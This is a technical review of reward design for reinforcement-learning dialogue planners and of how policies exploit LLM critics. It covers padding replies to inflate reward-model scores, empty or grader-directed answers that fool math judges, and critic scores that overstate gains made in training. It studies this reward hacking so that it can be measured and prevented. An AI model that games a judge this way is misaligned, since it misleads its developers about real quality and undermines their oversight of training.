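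Failed negotiations count as 0 in the average, so dividing the ratio by the deal rate gives the average ratio among completed deals, which rose from about 0.34 to 0.55. For the bicycle, that would be a fall in price from about \$86 to \$78. Despite the ten lost deals, the trained planner does better on average unless a failed negotiation is scored below about −2.1, which would mean that losing the bicycle is as bad as paying over \$180 for it. The trade looks good for most buyers, but a company that measures its purchasing system by completed orders could consider it a failure.

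Rakib and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off in DPDP, another planner. Its fast version, which chooses a strategy directly, reached a deal in 74.5% of cases with a ratio of 0.4108. Its slower version, which simulates possible continuations before choosing, reached a deal in 97.3% of cases with a ratio of 0.2728. Both measures can also improve together. In DialogXpert with its largest language model, reinforcement learning raised the deal rate from 87.5% to 97.5% and the ratio from 0.2952 to 0.4389. When failing to reach a deal scores 0, a policy can raise its average by closing more deals or by getting better prices, and how far it can do both depends on the simulated seller.

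### Partial credit and a disputed value

In tutoring, the teacher receives a reward of 0.5 when the student translates part of the sentence. Rakib and colleagues criticise this value in their own system because it may not reflect how much has been achieved when the student has translated one word out of five. Going from no attempt to one correct word raises the reward by 1, the next three words add nothing, and the last word adds 0.5. A teacher trained on these numbers has a strong incentive to get any correct word out of the student and a weaker one to get the student to finish the sentence.

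The order of the tutoring verdicts is also open to question. An incorrect translation scores −1 and no attempt scores −0.5, so a student who tries and fails costs the teacher more than one who doesn't try. Suppose an attempt is at least partly right with probability $p$, and otherwise wrong. Counting only that turn's score, encouraging the attempt pays when

$$0.5p - (1 - p) > -0.5,$$

which requires $p$ to be above one third. With a weaker student, the teacher earns more by keeping the conversation away from the exercise. PPDPP uses these middle values only if the conversation fails at the last turn, but DialogXpert uses them at every turn. Its estimate of later rewards can make up for the immediate loss, provided that the wrong attempt helps the student later.

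There is also a disagreement over the value of "same" in emotional support, involving two datasets: ESConv, which PPDPP uses, and ExTES, a larger and more varied extension of ESConv.

| Mapping | Worse | Same | Better | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deng and colleagues, ESConv | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| He and colleagues, both datasets | −1 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Rakib and colleagues, ESConv | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
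| Rakib and colleagues, ExTES | −1 | 0.5 | omitted | 1 |

Rakib and colleagues describe their mappings as consistent with earlier planners, including LDPP, but on ExTES they assign +0.5 when the patient is unchanged, where He and colleagues assign −0.5. If the +0.5 is meant literally, it would be harmful, because DialogXpert could receive it every turn while the patient stayed the same.

Their results suggest a misprint. They trained DialogXpert on ExTES and tested it on ESConv, where it succeeded 99.4% of the time in an average of 2.28 turns. Training on ESConv itself gave 98.8% and 2.31 turns, and without reinforcement learning the system needed 3.53 turns. A planner rewarded for leaving patients unchanged would be unlikely to finish so quickly. But Rakib and colleagues say explicitly that they left out "better" on ExTES, so a missing minus sign does not fully explain the line. Their comparison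 with LDPP on ExTES (97.8% against 90.3% success) is also uncertain, because the two percentages may rest on different mappings.

These planners provide little direct evidence about how the score values affect learning. Deng and colleagues varied the number of samples but not the four scores, and Rakib and colleagues varied the candidate strategies and the amount of exploration. A clean test would train the same planner twice, once with "better" scored as 0.1 and once as 0.5, then compare the two versions on a measure that uses neither number.

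### Averaged verdicts and binary rewards

Deng and colleagues tested whether the reward should be an average of ten verdicts or a single verdict. They first compared the critic's verdicts with human labels, using the F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels. They then trained planners with each kind of reward, always using ten samples to decide when a conversation was complete, so that only the reward differed.

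| Measure | Ten samples | One sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with human labels (F1), negotiation | 93.7 | 91.4 |
| Agreement with human labels (F1), support | 93.4 | 88.2 |
| Agreement with human labels (F1), tutoring | 94.6 | 90.3 |
| Negotiation: average turns | 5.62 | 5.87 |
| Negotiation: deal rate | 61.17% | 59.57% |
| Negotiation: sale-to-list ratio | 0.3376 | 0.2623 |
| Support: average turns | 4.56 | 4.67 |
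| Support: success rate | 84.62% | 83.07% |
| Tutoring: average turns | 3.03 | 3.29 |
| Tutoring: success rate | 84.07% | 79.65% |

Every comparison favours averaging, though some differences are tiny, at two conversations out of 130 in support and five out of 113 in tutoring. The clearest gain is in the negotiation price. Deng and colleagues explain the gains by noting that an average can take many more values than a single verdict, which makes outcomes easier to tell apart. That explanation fits support and tutoring better than negotiation, where a single verdict already contains a price.

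Noise reduction may be the simpler explanation. Suppose the critic returns "better" 60% of the time, "solved" 30% and "same" 10%. A single verdict then has an average value of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. Averaging ten independent verdicts keeps the expected value at 0.55 but reduces the standard deviation to about 0.13. Because the expected reward is the same, so is the best policy, and averaging only helps the planner find that policy within 1,000 conversations.

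Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, seem to have found the opposite, that coarser rewards are better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot to write empathetic replies. To test reward designs, they fine-tuned WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model that outputs only a number, on pairs of better and worse replies.

When Zhang and colleagues used WorldPM's raw score as the reward, the policy began to exploit it after about 3,000 training samples. The reward rose quickly and the replies became much longer. They then used as the reward WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the policy's reply was better than a fixed, good reference reply, and exploitation began after about 4,000 samples. A binary reward, better or not better, delayed exploitation further. Zhang and colleagues show training curves for this last result but don't state the length of the delay.

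They trace the long replies to the preference data, in which the better reply was usually also the longer one. WorldPM had learned to favor length too strongly, although it chose the better reply in 98.0% of test pairs. Their own judge, a language model that reasons in words before comparing two replies, scored 93.3% on the same kind of test, but training against it showed no sudden jump in reward. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binary rewards, because their judge also reasons in words and was used with another model that rewarded human-sounding language.

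Deng and colleagues' findings are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' because "continuous" means something different in each paper. Averaging ten verdicts gives a less noisy estimate of the same expected reward, whereas making a probability binary changes the reward itself. Suppose that padding a reply raises its estimated chance of beating the reference from 0.6 to 0.9 without making it any better. If the reward is the probability, padding increases it by 0.3. If the reward is binary with a cut-off at 0.5, padding doesn't change it, because the shorter reply was already above the cut-off.

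Binary rewards still leave an incentive to pad replies. If padding raises the estimate from 0.45 to 0.55, the continuous reward rises by 0.1 and the binary reward by a full point. Padding no longer helps replies that are already clearly ahead, so the incentive is concentrated among close calls. This fits Zhang and colleagues' observation that exploitation started later but still occurred.

The experiments also measured different things on different policies. Deng and colleagues' planner chooses among a handful of strategies and can't pad its replies, while the policy in *Echo-N1* writes every word. Deng and colleagues judged success with the same kind of critic that supplied the reward, so their test could show faster learning but not exploitation. A developer could combine the two ideas by averaging several verdicts to reduce the noise and then applying a cut-off, but neither experiment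 tested this.

The reference reply determines how hard a binary reward is to earn. For the final chatbot, Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro replies that were rated 3 out of 5 as references, and they removed examples where the untrained policy already beat the reference reliably. Almost every reply would score 1 against an easier reference and might score 0 against an excellent one, and in either case the policy would have little to learn from.

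The way two scores are combined also affects what is learned. The chatbot's total reward is the sum of a binary score for empathy and a binary score for sounding human, so a cold but natural reply earns as much as a kind but robotic one. To train the judge, Zhang and colleagues instead multiplied a quality score for its reasoning, from 0 to 1, by 1 if its choice was correct and by 0 if it was wrong, so good reasoning towards the wrong choice earned nothing. When they dropped the reasoning score and rewarded only the choice, the judge's reward soon levelled off and its accuracy on held-out examples declined.

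### Capping the score

A cap removes the incentive at the top of the scale but keeps the steps below it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use one to train a language model that imitates particular people, the kind of model that could play the user in dialogue training. A judge sees two replies, one from the real person and one from the model, and rates from 1 to 7 which of them the person wrote. A 1 means that the judge is confident in the real reply, a 4 that it can't tell, and a 7 that it is confident in the imitation. The reward is

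$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6},$$

where $s$ is the rating. A 4 earns 0.5, and a 5, 6 or 7 earns about 0.67. Wang and colleagues argue that an imitation shouldn't seem much more human than the human, and that a very high rating may be a sign of exploitation. They report seeing such exploitation in preliminary experiments, but their main results include no run without the cap, so the size of its effect is unknown.

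The cap also favours consistency. Under it, a model that always gets a 4 earns 0.5, while a model that gets a 7 half the time and a 1 half the time earns only 0.33, even though their average ratings are the same. In PPDPP, raising the value of "better" towards that of "solved" similarly favours steady middling results over a mix of high and low ones.

Setting the cap at 5 instead of 4 leaves a small reward for seeming more human than the real person. In the human evaluation, participants picked the trained model's chat message over the real one 57% of the time (±5 percentage points), and its Reddit comment 50% of the time. The reward for seeming more human might explain the chat result, but Wang and colleagues also penalised replies of unusual length, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

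### What is left of the mapping under GRPO

Wang and colleagues train with GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, therefore has no effect. This means that it doesn't matter that the capped reward has a maximum of 0.67 instead of 1, or whether a binary reward uses 0 and 1 or −1 and 1. If the KL penalty is a separate term, rescaling the rewards doesn't change its relative strength.

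The spacing of the verdicts still matters when a group contains at least three different ones. Take four replies with the verdicts "same", "better", "better" and "solved". PPDPP's values and LDPP's values give these advantages:

| Verdict | With "better" at 0.5 | With "better" at 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same | −1.61 | −1.26 |
| Better (two replies) | +0.23 | −0.14 |
| Solved | +1.15 | +1.54 |

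Training makes the two middling replies more likely if "better" is set at 0.5 and less likely if it is set at 0.1. A cap also changes the spacing between scores, so normalisation does not remove its effect. If all the replies in a group reach the cap, the policy learns nothing from that group, even if the judge's original ratings differed.

When a group contains only two different verdicts, the distance between their rewards has no effect on the advantages. This can reverse the choice between strategies A and B. Suppose each group has two replies, one using each strategy, and the developer has set "better" at 0.6, so that A has the higher expected reward. B's reply still gets the higher verdict 70% of the time. The reply with the higher verdict always receives an advantage of +1 and the other −1, so B's average advantage is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$ and training moves towards B. The result would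 be the same with "better" at 0.9.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes this because it makes a narrow win count as much as a heavy loss. As groups containing both strategies get larger, the standard deviation varies less between groups, and the preference for A eventually returns. With small groups, even carefully chosen values may produce a policy that mostly maximises how often it wins.

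## How far critics agree with people, before and after training

A critic's verdicts may be wrong whatever numbers a developer assigns to them, so developers often compare the verdicts with human judgements of the same conversations before training starts. This check can rule out an incompetent critic, but it can't guarantee that the critic will stay accurate, because training changes the conversations it judges.

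### Agreement on fixed conversations

Deng and colleagues compared verdicts from ChatGPT and two open 13-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and LLaMA-2-Chat, with human labels on 50 simulated conversations from each of their three tasks. All three models did well in negotiation and emotional support. In tutoring, where the verdict has a definite right answer, the two open models couldn't tell whether the student's Italian was correct. Deng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of Italian in the models' training data.

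ChatGPT's F1 scores were about 94 on all three tasks, but fifty conversations are a small sample. If each one supplied a single label and the critic got 47 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. An F1 score also doesn't show which verdicts the critic confuses. Mistaking "worse" for "the same" has little effect, but mistaking "better" for "solved" can end the conversation and reward the planner. In emotional support, the human labels are themselves guesses from a transcript, since there is no real patient to ask.

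A larger comparison comes from Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, a test environment in which two characters with private goals talk for up to 20 turns. One might be trying to sell a car for at least \$3,400. GPT-4 and pre-screened crowd workers rated 200 of these conversations on seven dimensions, following the same instructions. Several workers rated each character, and their average served as the human score. How well GPT-4's scores correlated with it depended on the dimension and on who played the character:

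| Dimension | Model played the character | Person played the character |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Achieving the goal | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial benefit | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge gained | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Keeping secrets | 0.22 | not reported |

Of the seven dimensions, goal achievement is the closest to what a dialogue critic judges, and GPT-4's ratings on it agreed fairly well with people's. Agreement was much worse on secrets and social rules, where GPT-4 often gave higher ratings than people did. A persuader rewarded for reaching its goal may break social rules to do so, and a critic like this one could easily miss it.

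The crowd workers agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.503 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). One person's opinion is therefore a poor gold label for this kind of conversation, and a study needs the average of several.

Both comparisons used models from June 2023, which are several generations behind current ones. A developer choosing a critic would have to measure agreement with people again, separately for each question the critic will answer.

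### Biases that an agreement figure can hide

When GPT-4 and the crowd workers disagreed, GPT-4 more often gave the higher score. Correlation doesn't reveal this leniency, since a judge that adds two points to every human score still correlates perfectly with people. Uniform leniency is harmless under GRPO, but in PPDPP it would make conversations cross the completion threshold too soon. Uneven leniency is more dangerous because a policy can exploit it.

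Length is a common example. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on SOTOPIA-style conversations with AMPO, a variant of GRPO. A language model judged how far each reply advanced the character's goal. In early runs the replies grew longer without any better strategy, so the researchers added a length penalty. When they removed it, the 7-billion-parameter model's output rose from 647 to 1,617 tokens per turn, including its reasoning, and its goal score in hard scenarios fell from 7.85 to 7.56. GPT-4o assigned the goal score after reading whole conversations. The first judge's scores for single replies had therefore at least allowed extra length that did not improve the conversation as a whole.

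However, judges don't always favour the longer speaker. In SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, people used 16.8 words per turn and GPT-4 used 45.5, but GPT-4 as judge still gave people higher goal scores, about 6 compared with 4.85 for GPT-4.

A judge that compares two texts may also favour one position, such as the first. PPDPP's critic avoids this problem because it reads one conversation at a time. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a persuasion test where the problem can arise, because ChatGPT picks the more persuasive of two replies. The usual remedy is to ask once in each order and count a win only if the same text is chosen both times.

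In that test ChatGPT also wrote the replies it was judging. The researchers warn that a language model may prefer dialogue it generated itself, and they added human evaluation after finding bias in the model's direct assessments. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) provides figures for a rough check. GPT-4's goal scores exceeded people's by 0.64 points when GPT-4 itself played the character and by 0.13 when GPT-3.5 did, which fits a preference for its own style. But on the average of all seven dimensions, GPT-4 overrated itself by 0.82 and the much weaker Mistral-7B by 0.84, which doesn't fit. Each figure rests on only 28 conversations, so they don't settle whether GPT-4 favors its own dialogue.

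Judges can also give different verdicts on the same dialogue from one run to the next, which is why PPDPP averages ten verdicts. Zhou and colleagues instead set the judge's temperature to zero, which makes its verdicts repeatable, including the mistaken ones.

### Stopping too early and too late

The critic used by Rakib and colleagues sometimes stopped emotional support conversations too early and tutoring conversations too late. They suggest better calibration as a remedy, but don't report how often either mistake occurred.

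The two mistakes distort the published results in opposite directions. Stopping early in emotional support counts an unfinished conversation as a success and lowers the average number of turns. Both of the usual measures improve, so DialogXpert's support results probably look better than they should. Stopping late in tutoring adds turns and may turn a success into a failure, so this error alone would make its tutoring results look worse.

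Checking whether a critic agrees with people on finished transcripts can miss conversations that stopped early. If a transcript ends with the patient saying "that helps, thank you", a human reader may also judge it a success.

### How the gap grew in SOTOPIA-π

SOTOPIA-π used GPT-4's ratings to improve Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. For each round of training, GPT-4 generated 100 social tasks, and models role-played ten conversations per task with different pairs of characters. GPT-4 then rated, from 0 to 10, how far each character had achieved its goal.

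In the first stage of the full method, GPT-4 played both characters, and Mistral learned to imitate the conversations with high ratings. In the second, the resulting model played both characters and learned from the top 20% of its own conversations for each task. This is milder than reinforcement learning with a policy gradient because it only imitates good examples and never pushes the model away from bad ones.

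The researchers tested each model in conversation with GPT-3.5, using 14 hard scenarios with two pairs of characters in each. GPT-4 and human annotators both rated the resulting 28 conversations.

| Model | GPT-4's goal score | People's goal score | Difference | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Trained on its own conversations only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
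| Trained on GPT-4's conversations only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Trained in both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 itself | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

The two-stage model gained 2.46 points in GPT-4's ratings, nearly catching up with GPT-4, but it gained only 1.40 points in people's ratings, a little over half as much, and remained almost a full point behind. The gain in people's ratings is probably real, although with so few conversations it just misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The fall in correlation from 0.76 to 0.58 could also be due to chance.

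Unless the wider gap is an accident of the small sample, the model must have learned to do something that GPT-4 overrates. Choosing highly rated conversations for training always picks out some that GPT-4 overrated by chance, but those chance errors don't explain the gap, because they don't carry over to new conversations like the ones in the test.

The other dimensions support this explanation. Training selected conversations by goal score alone, and GPT-4's goal scores exceeded people's by 0.36 before training and 1.42 after. On the average of all seven dimensions, the gap was 0.84 before and 0.85 after. It narrowed for believability and social rules but widened for knowledge gained, so the match isn't perfect.

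The gap widened mostly in the model that imitated GPT-4. A preference for GPT-4's style may have contributed, but GPT-4 overrated its own play by only 0.64, half as much as it overrated the imitating model's. The smaller model may have learned GPT-4's style without matching its skill.

The conversation partner's scores suggest what the missing skill could be. When GPT-4 played, people rated its goal achievement 5.25 and its partner's 3.64. When the two-stage model played, it got 4.29 and its partner got 5.55. Wang, Yu and colleagues take the partner's higher score as a sign that both sides more often got what they wanted. The model may also have learned to reach agreement by giving way, which would lose money in a price negotiation. GPT-4 may have counted the friendly ending as success.

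Human ratings are not exact either. The annotators agreed on goal achievement 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.60. These figures are consistent only if the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, with 50% agreement expected by chance. The researchers also replaced about 20% of the annotations because two raters strongly disagreed. This makes the averages more stable but may hide conversations that are hard to judge.

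### When one critic both trains and grades

The growing gap in SOTOPIA-π came to light because the researchers paid people to rate the trained model. If $Q$ is the quality that people perceive and $E$ is the critic's error, the critic's score is $C = Q + E$, and training changes it by

$$\Delta C = \Delta Q + \Delta E.$$

For the two-stage model, $2.46 = 1.40 + 1.06$. A test that uses only the training critic measures the total, 2.46, but can't separate it into its two parts. An agreement check before training can't separate them either, because it measures $E$ on the old policy's conversations, not $\Delta E$.

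DialogXpert's main results come from a circular test of this kind. With Vicuna as its language model, it succeeded in 96.5% of support conversations and 98.8% of tutoring conversations. Rakib and colleagues compare these rates with 84.6% and 84.1% for PPDPP, which they also list as running on Vicuna. But the PPDPP figures are identical to those Deng and colleagues obtained with ChatGPT as helper, user and critic, whereas in DialogXpert a single shared model fills all three roles. The two sets of success rates therefore come from different critics and different simulated users. If the shared model was Vicuna, as the description implies, DialogXpert's tutoring result also depends on the judgement of a model that Deng and colleagues had found unable to assess Italian.

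Rakib and colleagues also asked people to compare the two planners, this time with both running on Vicuna. The table shows the critics' success rates beside these preferences and beside Deng and colleagues' human comparisons of PPDPP with three methods that use no reinforcement learning. The three methods are Ask-an-Expert; ProCoT, which prompts the model to plan before it replies; and ICL-AIF, which gives the model written feedback on simulated conversations. In negotiation, success means reaching a deal.

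| Task and systems | Success rates | People's overall preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support: DialogXpert, PPDPP | 96.5%, 84.6% | 51%, 41% |
| Tutoring: DialogXpert, PPDPP | 98.8%, 84.1% | 40%, 38% |
| Support: PPDPP, ProCoT | 84.6%, 79.2% | 30%, 11% |
| Support: PPDPP, Ask-an-Expert | 84.6%, 80.0% | 34%, 24% |
| Support: PPDPP, ICL-AIF | 84.6%, 80.8% | 29%, 22% |
| Negotiation: PPDPP, ICL-AIF | 61.2%, 36.2% | 62%, 4% |
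| Negotiation: PPDPP, Ask-an-Expert | 61.2%, 45.2% | 31%, 18% |
| Negotiation: PPDPP, ProCoT | 61.2%, 53.2% | 27%, 21% |

In emotional support, DialogXpert leads by 12 points in success and by 10 points in human preference. These results are compatible if both planners solve most cases, because people are then usually choosing between two successes and should show only a modest preference. The tutoring results are harder to reconcile, since DialogXpert leads by almost 15 points with the critics but by only 2 points with people. People slightly preferred PPDPP for spotting the student's errors, by 43% to 42%.

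The human comparison is too small to be conclusive. Four annotators each judged 20 items, giving 80 judgements per task. On the support task, 51% against 41% is about 41 judgements against 33. If the annotators had chosen at random in those 74 judgements, one side would have led by eight or more about 40% of the time. The lead on the tutoring task is one or two judgements.

The annotators also answered a different question from the critic's. They chose the better of two possible next replies to the same partial conversation. Such ratings can show that a reply is more comforting, but not whether the patient's problem was solved several turns later or whether the conversation stopped too early. The annotators had backgrounds in computer science and language processing, so they judged support and teaching as outsiders.

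Wang, Zhang and colleagues report 100% success in support, tutoring and negotiation with a method called NRPA-GD. Without training a model, it simulates complete conversations in advance, scores how they end and shifts probability towards the strategies that led to the best one. This search also optimises against the evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly accepted 5% of failed conversations, it would accept at least one of ten independent failed simulations about 40% of the time.

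NRPA-GD has a shallow version and a deeper one that needs more computation. Both reach a 100% success rate, so that measure doesn't distinguish them. Human annotators preferred the deeper version overall, but they compared it only with the shallow one, so their preference doesn't show how either would do against another planner. In negotiation, they also found the deeper version better at reaching satisfactory outcomes. Yet with ChatGPT as the underlying model, the buyer's share of the price range fell from 0.64 to 0.52 as the search got deeper. When a dialogue ends in a price, the evaluation should include that price, however people rate the conversation.

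### Evidence that some of the gains are real

People preferred PPDPP overall in all six of the comparisons that Deng and colleagues ran, and the size of the preference followed the critic's figures. In support dialogues, both the critic and the three annotators put PPDPP furthest ahead of ProCoT and least far ahead of ICL-AIF. In negotiation, the order by deal rate matched the order by human preference. Six comparisons can't prove much, and the annotators again judged responses, but a critic that no longer agreed with people would be unlikely to match them on both orders.

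PPDPP's human evaluation did not compare the planner before and after reinforcement learning, which raised success in support dialogues from 73.1% to 84.6% according to the critic. PPDPP could therefore beat the other three methods in the human evaluation because of its design, even if part of the gain from reinforcement learning was critic error.

In the AMPO study, models first learned from examples and then went through reinforcement learning with a language model's ratings as the reward. Three annotators compared the final model with the version trained only on examples, one trained by ordinary GRPO and an earlier method, and preferred AMPO on goal achievement, relationship and financial benefit. Wang, Li and colleagues also looked for reward hacking and report no evidence of it. They supplement their GPT-4o scores with results from other language-model judges.

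This is good evidence that the training helped, but it doesn't show that the judge measured the size of the improvement correctly. People also gave SOTOPIA-π's model higher scores after training, and the judge's scores still overstated its progress. Changing judges also wouldn't expose an error that the judges share, such as scoring polite endings too highly.

AMPO and SOTOPIA-π also differ in their rewards, which could matter. AMPO's reward included the length penalty, which removed one error before it could grow, while SOTOPIA-π used GPT-4's goal score without a similar correction.

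### What a sound test needs

The quantity to measure is the change in the gap between critic and people. If $C$ is the critic's average score and $H$ the human average for the same conversations, it is

$$(C_{\text{after}} - H_{\text{after}}) - (C_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{before}}).$$

A value near zero means that people confirm the improvement in full. For SOTOPIA-π's goal score it is $1.42 - 0.36 = 1.06$.

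To measure agreement before and after training, a developer would run the policies from before and after reinforcement learning on the same unused cases. People who don't know which policy produced each conversation would then rate whole conversations and answer the same question the critic is asked. Ratings of single replies can help explain why one policy is better, but they can't replace ratings of the outcome.

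Twenty or thirty conversations are too few. If the difference between the critic's rating and the human rating has a standard deviation of 2.5 points across conversations, a test would need about 100 conversations per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change in the average difference. Wang, Yu and colleagues paid their annotators in the United States \$1.50 per task. At that rate, two ratings for each of 200 conversations would cost \$600, which is too little for cost alone to justify skipping the test.

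When the success rate is close to 100%, people should mostly check conversations that the critic accepted. If they check 130 and find no mistakes, the critic probably wrongly accepted fewer than about 2.3% of all the conversations it accepted. If they find 20 mistakes, a reported success rate of 100% means a true rate of about 85%.

Developers need to check separately whether the critic ends conversations too early. During testing, they can let each conversation continue for a few turns after the critic has declared success, without signalling this to the policy, and see whether the patient still feels better. This is easy with a simulated user, but it can only show how the simulation would have continued. Reports from real people some days later, or trials with real customers, would test the simulated user as well as the critic.

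## How training finds and magnifies a critic's errors

Training reinforces a flawed sentence only if the policy sometimes writes it and the critic accepts it. If the critic always rejects the sentence, training makes it rarer.

### Exposure

Exposure combines these two conditions. Suppose the starting policy produces a flawed pattern in a share $p$ of its replies, and the critic accepts the pattern with probability $f$, its false-positive rate for that pattern. The exposure is $p \times f$, and a training step with $N$ replies gives the pattern on average

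$$N \times p \times f$$

undeserved rewards. With 256 replies per step, two patterns might compare as follows:

| Pattern | Share of replies | Critic accepts | Rewards per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 61% | 3.1 |
| B | 0.5% | 90% | 1.2 |

A collects rewards 2.7 times as fast as B, although B would seem the most worrying to someone who tested only the critic. A's lead also tends to grow, because rewards make A more common in later training steps, where it can collect more of them.

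### Predicting which flaw comes first

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure predicts which flaw a policy exploits first. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. A separate program supplied the gold label. The researchers studied 14 kinds of empty answer, such as stray symbols, bare claims of correctness and text that imitates an instruction to the grader. For each of seven judges, they measured how often it accepted a typical example of each kind.

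Without intervention, the model wrote such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, which would earn less than 0.03 rewards per step even from a judge that accepted all of them. The researchers therefore made them more common by fine-tuning the starting policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with empty ones. Each kind of empty answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three starting policies. This let the researchers vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how readily the judge accepted it.

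The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. A run counted as exploitation if one kind of wrong but accepted answer rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row. In all 12 runs, the first kind to meet this threshold had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six, and in five it had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency in the policy's output.

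Exposure also predicted when exploitation began. It began after a pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took. In the main runs, no pattern that started below 1.92 rewards per step led to exploitation, but these runs lasted only 300 steps, and such patterns might have grown in a longer run.

Planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would expect by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore added six runs with only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six. Two of these runs closely match the example of A and B. In both, the more common pattern started at about 3.3 rewards per step, and it took off at steps 50 and 60. The pattern the judge accepted more readily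 started at 0.9 and 1.4 rewards per step.

In one of those two runs, the second pattern began to spread 20 steps later and eventually replaced the first. This can happen because GRPO compares replies within a group. Once A fills almost every group, the average acceptance rate in a group is about 61%, so a B reply, with its 90% chance of acceptance, usually does better than the others. B then takes over if the policy still writes it occasionally. In the other run, B had disappeared from the outputs by then, and A stayed. Six runs in the whole study had a later takeover, each time by a pattern with a higher false-positive rate, so exposure predicts which pattern is exploited first better than which is exploited at the end.

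Blocking a single pattern did not prevent exploitation either. When the researchers repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the pattern that had originally dominated, another pattern began to spread rapidly, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

### Why a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small language model to check mathematical answers. The fine-tuned judge recognised more correct answers than the original model, but the policy they trained against it learned to exploit the judge. They saw no exploitation when they used the original model as the judge in training.

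Lyu and colleagues compared the same two judges on hard problems, with planted patterns. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, the fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate and the original 93.3%. But the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the empty patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

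High accuracy does not in itself make a judge exploitable. Another judge, xVerify, was 98.5% accurate, almost never accepted an empty answer, and held up in every training run. An accuracy test measures how a judge treats the answers a policy usually writes, which are hardly ever empty. Fine-tuning a judge can improve it on those answers while making it worse on rare ones that training the policy later makes common.

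### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 21 runs that combined planted patterns with hard problems, and in none of the 12 runs on easy problems. The starting model had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times.

GRPO makes a reward worth more when few replies in the group receive one. Take a group of eight replies in which the judge accepts a share $q$. Accepted replies score 1 and the others 0, so the mean is $q$ and an accepted reply exceeds it by $1-q$. The sample standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. The advantage of an accepted reply is therefore

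$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

If the judge accepts only one of the eight replies in a group, that reply's advantage is $\sqrt{6.125}$, or about 2.5. (The earlier figure of 2.6 comes from dividing by eight instead of seven in the standard deviation.) If the judge accepts six, each accepted reply has an advantage of only 0.54. An empty answer that receives the only reward in its group therefore moves the policy more than four times as much as one that is rewarded alongside five real solutions.

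In the first steps of training, the judges that the policy could fool accepted about a fifth of replies to hard problems and nearly two thirds of replies to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted reply has an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

Honest success also gives an exploit more competition. A pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's replies in general. Pattern A, at 61%, easily beats an average of 21% on hard problems but falls just short of 64% on easy ones, where training would make it slightly rarer. Pattern B, at 90%, would still gain on easy problems, but more slowly. Lyu and colleagues built this comparison into a second score,

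$$\frac{p\,(f - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}},$$

where $q_0$ is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy. It separated the patterns that the policy exploited from the rest slightly better than exposure did, mainly because it gave low scores to patterns on easy problems. Difficulty may not explain the whole contrast, however, because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources.

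### Errors that spread and errors that stay put

Training does not magnify every error that it rewards. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines models trained to write programs, with a reward for code that passes a set of tests. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so only wrong code was rewarded. Yet the amount of reward going to wrong programs stayed flat in two of the three families of runs and fell in the third.

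The likely reason is that these errors were specific to their tasks. The set of tasks that rewarded wrong programs was clear early in training and hardly changed afterwards. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is no use on the next, whereas an empty answer that fools a judge can work on any problem. A reassuring closing sentence is similarly reusable, because it fits almost any support conversation.

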